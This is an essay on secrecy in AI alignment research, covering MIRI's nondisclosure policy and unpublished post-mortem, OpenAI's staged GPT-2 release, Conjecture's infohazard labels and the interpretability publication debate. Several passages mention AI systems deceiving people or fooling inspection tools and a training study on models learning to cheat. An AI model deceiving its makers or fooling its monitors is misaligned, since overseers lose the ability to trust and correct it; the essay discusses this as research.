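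Faraday's sealed note suggests another method. A group could write down what it expects to achieve in the next two years, add some random text, and publish a cryptographic hash of the document. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice nobody can work out the file from the code or produce a different file with the same code. When the group later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the forecast hasn't changed. MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances were fairly accurate, according to the employee who commented on them in 2025. MIRI could have proved this later if it had published hashes of the estimates when it made them. It would have had to publish every one, because otherwise it could reveal only the forecasts that turned out well.

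Donors couldn't have learned everything from any of these methods, but a confidential review and a set of sealed forecasts would have required little of MIRI. MIRI doesn't appear to have announced either for the 2017 directions. It mostly told donors that it was making progress and wanted to make more, and it never claimed to have made a great private discovery. This makes an honest mistake about how well the research was going seem more likely than deliberate deception.

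### The missing post-mortem

MIRI has not published a detailed account of what it tried in the research directions it began in 2017 or how each attempt went wrong. Such an account could make the work useful to other people even though it failed.

One writer on the EA Forum complained that for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, whether it had worked, or why. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to accept correction, and called them failures, but the writer knew of no detailed analysis of what had gone wrong with MIRI's approaches. MIRI's staff did write about their general mistakes, such as errors in choosing or managing projects. The writer found this of limited use because other researchers could not check MIRI's conclusions against the details, and so had to either trust its judgment or risk repeating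 its mistakes.

The lack of detail may also discourage people from trying new ideas. The same writer thought researchers were afraid to suggest very strange approaches because they imagined that MIRI had already tried them, failed, and either kept the failure secret or never got around to writing it up. A student who thinks of a new way to build transparent programs can't find out whether MIRI has tried it. She may give up a good idea that nobody has tested, or spend three years discovering a flaw that MIRI already knew about.

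There is a serious argument for keeping the details private anyway. A failed project may be close to working, and many of MIRI's staff still had some hope for this one. Suppose its method broke down on large programs only because the engineers had designed one component badly. A good post-mortem would reveal this, and an AI company with far more engineers and computers could then fix the component and use the method to build more powerful systems, without caring about the transparency MIRI had wanted.

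The harm a post-mortem could do depends on why the project failed. If the theory was wrong, a post-mortem would save other people time and give capabilities researchers little they could use. If the theory was right and MIRI had carried it out badly, the details would be far more useful to alignment researchers, but also more dangerous. Soares could not tell which was true, so he had some reason to be cautious.

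A commenter on the EA Forum who had a poor opinion of MIRI's work offered a broader defence as a devil's advocate. If AGI is very near, they argued, one of the few plans that might help is for a careful group to build it first, and such a group would be foolish to share its methods. Another commenter replied that it was arrogant and unrealistic for a small group working alone to expect to beat a whole field of researchers who were basically collaborating. Neither had evidence that MIRI was trying to build AGI itself during these years.

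The argument for caution is much stronger for some parts of a post-mortem than for others.

| What MIRI could release | What outsiders would learn | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers, costs, dates, goals and missed targets | Whether MIRI planned and managed the project well | Very little |
| A general list of failed approaches | Which ideas to avoid or try differently | Might point capabilities researchers to a promising idea |
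| Code, proofs and experimental results | Why each approach failed | Someone might repair and use them |

MIRI could publish the information in the first row without describing any algorithms. Donors could then see how much the project had cost, when its leaders began to doubt it and how long they took to stop. MIRI could also show the technical details to a few trusted researchers, as the 2018 policy allowed, and ask them whether anyone should repeat the work. It may have done so privately.

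MIRI may have had better things to do than write a history of an abandoned project, especially after some of the people who worked on it had left. Such a history also gets harder to write as memories fade. Larks knew of at least one case from 2010 in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it.

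## How did other groups decide what to keep private?

Axios reported in November 2018 that MIRI was the first prominent research organization to stop publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous AI research. OpenAI's Jack Clark hoped others could learn from the result, but other researchers would not be able to observe most of the consequences because they would happen inside MIRI.

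Clark already supported withholding some research. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (August 2018), he accepted that selective openness would definitely slow science down but thought it was worth it. Several experts suggested copying computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its developers first and gives them time to fix it. This practice suits software bugs better than theories of optimization, because developers can often fix a bug in weeks. The "fix" for an idea that hastens AGI would be a solution to alignment, and nobody knew how long that would take.

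### OpenAI and GPT-2

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter came out months before MIRI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not following MIRI's example.

OpenAI acted on this expectation in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, the training data or the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam.

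OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, about three times as many as the first, and shared two larger versions with partners who were studying how society could prepare. Before each release, it considered how soon others might build something similar and whether anyone was misusing the models already available. It released the full model that November.

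OpenAI published the idea behind its model and withheld the model, whereas MIRI withheld ideas. OpenAI could also see what people did with a small model before it released a bigger one. MIRI couldn't do this with a theory of optimization, because a theory has no smaller version to release first.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of language researchers to OpenAI's decision as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. But they could still read the paper and try the small model, while MIRI's critics had no such access to its undisclosed research.

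OpenAI cited its charter and similar debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity, but did not mention MIRI. The charter is now mainly of historical interest. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, OpenAI issued new principles in 2026 that mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter.

### Kosoy asks for a shared policy

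Writing on LessWrong in September 2020, Vanessa Kosoy called for alignment researchers to debate in public what they should withhold and to agree on guidelines. She wanted such guidelines for her own research and presumed that others would too.

One commenter thought alignment researchers should not write these rules without the rest of the AI field, since people get defensive when outsiders push rules on them. Kosoy answered that most of the field did not share her assumptions about the danger. She was mostly uninterested in the field's input, because its members were the people she wanted to keep things from. The commenter would have been right about rules for all of machine learning, which need wide consent to work, but Kosoy did not need anyone's consent to decide what she would publish.

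The commenter also mentioned the "unilateralist's curse", which is a good reason for a shared policy. Suppose five groups find the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each group decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. If they vote and publish only when a majority thinks the idea is safe, the chance of publication falls below 1%.

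Another participant suggested a more modest measure, a web page with advice and a list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence. Nonlinear summarized a procedure that a researcher can follow alone. The researcher first asks how large an effect the information could have, and stops worrying if it is small. If it is large, she asks whether others already know the information or will soon find it. If so, it makes more sense to control what people do with it than to keep it secret. Soares, however, thought the first question was very hard to answer for the kind of insight MIRI was looking for.

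### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture, an alignment company, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. The company hoped that outsiders would hold it to the rules, and that groups with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other with secrets. The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI, such as code, a technique or a theory for training networks faster. It even covers Conjecture's interest in a technique others have already published, since revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

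A new project goes through these steps:

1. The project leader meets the "infohazard coordinator", who was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive. They discuss what information the project covers, where it already exists in writing, who knows it and who should.
2. They label the project. Conjecture can share a *secret* project only with named individuals, a *private* one with chosen groups, such as its own staff or another alignment organization, and a *public* one with anybody. Any project that might conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Anyone can ask for this label, and Leahy needs a good reason to refuse.
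3. If the project is secret, they list everyone who knows about it and anything those people may tell others. To add a colleague, a member asks the leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto even a unanimous choice.
4. To change the label from secret to private, Leahy and every member of the project must agree. To make private information public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.
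5. If someone leaks a secret on purpose, Conjecture dismisses them, even if they are a senior leader. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional, unless he is the suspect.

Conjecture was still looking for the trusted outsiders when it published the policy. The people it was considering included Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

Conjecture restricted secrets inside the company because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. It also recognized that secrecy could be lonely, since most employees got most of their social life from coworkers, and much of that was talking about projects. It worried that a stressed or isolated person would be more likely to leak, and two colleagues volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

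| | MIRI's 2018 policy | Conjecture's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Results stay internal, usually until someone names a specific safety benefit | Each project gets a label, and possible capabilities advances start as secret |
| Who decides on release | Not specified | Every project member, plus the coordinator if the project is secret |
| Secrecy between colleagues | Researchers can share unfinished ideas internally | Only people who need to know |
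| Outside review | Not required | A strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |

Conjecture's default was more open than MIRI's for harmless results but stricter for dangerous ideas. An engineer at Conjecture who thought of a faster way to train networks could tell a colleague only if that colleague was on the list of people allowed to know. She could still say that she had a secret project, which is roughly the rule Jessica Taylor had wanted at MIRI.

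Conjecture's release rules also strongly favour secrecy, because every project member must agree to publish and the outsiders must then approve too. If five members each have a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, all five will agree only 59% of the time.

One reader complained, fairly, that Conjecture had described a process but, apart from giving five examples, had not explained how to tell whether an idea was hazardous. Conjecture decided who would judge, which MIRI had left open in 2018, but it had no better method than MIRI for judging. A written policy also doesn't show how often people followed it.

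Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Kosoy were among those who commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, so people connected with MIRI had a chance to influence it. Conjecture did not say it had modelled the policy on MIRI's.

Anthropic has described an approach with no default for or against publishing. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

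### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

By 2023, alignment researchers were arguing about whether to publish interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. An engineer who can see how a network plans might notice that it is planning to deceive her, but might also learn how to make it plan better.

In *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous*, Soares argued for more caution, though his position was milder than MIRI's 2018 policy. He supported the research, guessed that it was not yet close to improving capabilities much, and thought secrecy would slow a field that needed to grow. But if the research ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to produce serious capabilities advances first, and researchers would need to make their work private before that happened. He wanted researchers from different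 organizations to share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, recommended a similar compromise. Researchers would publish most work widely, but would first show anything with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people. They also warned against relying too much on past experience, because five harmless minor papers are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless, and interpretability may have seemed harmless only because it didn't yet work very well.

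Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, was one of several researchers asked for their opinions. He wanted a large field that included academics, and opposed secrecy. He thought researchers would become paralysed if they tried to predict every indirect effect of a paper. If publishing a result would do more harm than good, he thought its author should usually have worked on something else. MIRI had instead wanted its staff to pursue such ideas in private.

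Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor, thought real success might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected anyone with that understanding to be able to improve existing systems enormously, and wanted groups to agree on confidentiality rules before they reached that point.

*Interpretability externalities case study* discusses a possible example of harm. Anthropic had published a study of "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Other researchers said the study inspired H3, a language model design they published in December 2022. In an ordinary model, each word can draw directly on every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. With H3, doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 words would multiply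 that computation by only about 2.2.

This looks like safety research that helped capabilities, but one commenter replied that no such advance had kept working as models got larger or contributed to the best systems. Another answered that interpretability had done equally little for alignment, and that more people were trying to use it for capabilities. The second commenter recommended studying narrower subjects, such as a model's values, because the results would be less useful for other purposes.

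Whether interpretability has ever improved AI systems depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, credits numerous fundamental improvements to long study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Much of that study was informal, unlike the highly structured work that interpretability researchers are best known for. Soares feared that interpretability would lead to more such improvements, but the post welcomes them and calls for methods that produce more.

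The number of people working on capabilities doesn't settle whether to publish either. One participant pointed out that if there are already many easy ways to improve a system, one more may change little, whereas a single workable alignment method could be very valuable because there are so few. Another commenter, replying to a post that urged alignment researchers to share ideas only with trusted colleagues, argued that alignment researchers need outside criticism more than other researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its error falls, but someone with a theory of how an AI might deceive people often has no such test and may need a critic to find the mistake.

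More recently, the argument has moved from whether to publish research to whether to do some of it at all. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defended studying how to use interpretability to train models. Critics worry that a network trained to look honest to an inspection tool could learn to fool the tool. Nanda was not sure that companies should use such methods in their most advanced models, but thought it a clear mistake not to find out. Some of the criticism concerned Goodfire, an interpretability company. A commenter on Nanda's post suspected that Goodfire's investors expected it to make money by helping to train leading models, though others disagreed. If the commenter was right, Goodfire would have a commercial reason to keep its best methods private, whatever its views on AGI.

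### What companies and safety groups withhold now

Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety can look the same from outside. Suppose a company finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. It has commercial reasons to hide this from competitors, and it may also want to avoid hastening AGI. If it finds a cheap way to make chatbots more honest, its only reason to hide the method is competition, since a company worried about safety would want its rivals to use it too. If it discovers that its own chatbot deceives customers, it may hide this to protect its reputation, even though other developers could learn from it.

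Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes much of the secrecy at large AI companies to reputation and competition. OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting staff publications around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and some people avoided projects they thought they would never be allowed to publish. A former researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers.

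*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) reports with confidence, from several accounts, that leading companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less certain why. These accounts are anonymous, and others disagree. One commenter, apparently an OpenAI researcher, had never met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks, but found that the company rewarded people more for changing its systems than for writing papers. Another suggested that companies withhold research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check, because this research also helps them build more capable systems. This is the closest to MIRI's reason for secrecy, but such methods are also commercially valuable, so it's hard to tell which reason matters more.

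Companies still publish a lot. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes an open-source tool for testing models and a study of "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train a model on examples of cheating while asking it to cheat. The model then doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks it to. Other developers could use this result to make their models safer, so Anthropic shares some useful training methods with competitors.

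Independent safety groups have less to sell, but they also leave work unpublished or avoid formal review, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with dangerous discoveries. According to Transformer, researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor, that they were too busy, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others thought AGI was too close to spend time writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

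Secrecy may do more damage to safety research than to product development. Nonlinear summarized an essay arguing that secret projects gradually become wasteful because their leaders no longer have to justify decisions to outsiders. One of Nonlinear's researchers asked why private companies, which also keep their work secret, don't fail in the same way. Another suggested that the need to make a profit limits their waste. Customers will leave if a chatbot is bad, but they can't see an unpublished study of whether the chatbot would deceive its makers, and they may never find out that the study was wrong.

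Outside reviewers could find such mistakes, but companies do not routinely let them. Transformer reported that AI companies had no formal system for outside vetting and little reason to send their work to reviewers they didn't know. In August 2025, however, Anthropic published its findings from a pilot exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. Such tests can reveal bad behavior that a developer has missed, but they don't give testers access to the developer's unpublished research. Someone in the discussion of closed-door research suggested asking a trusted intermediary to read it and decide which details would be safe to share.
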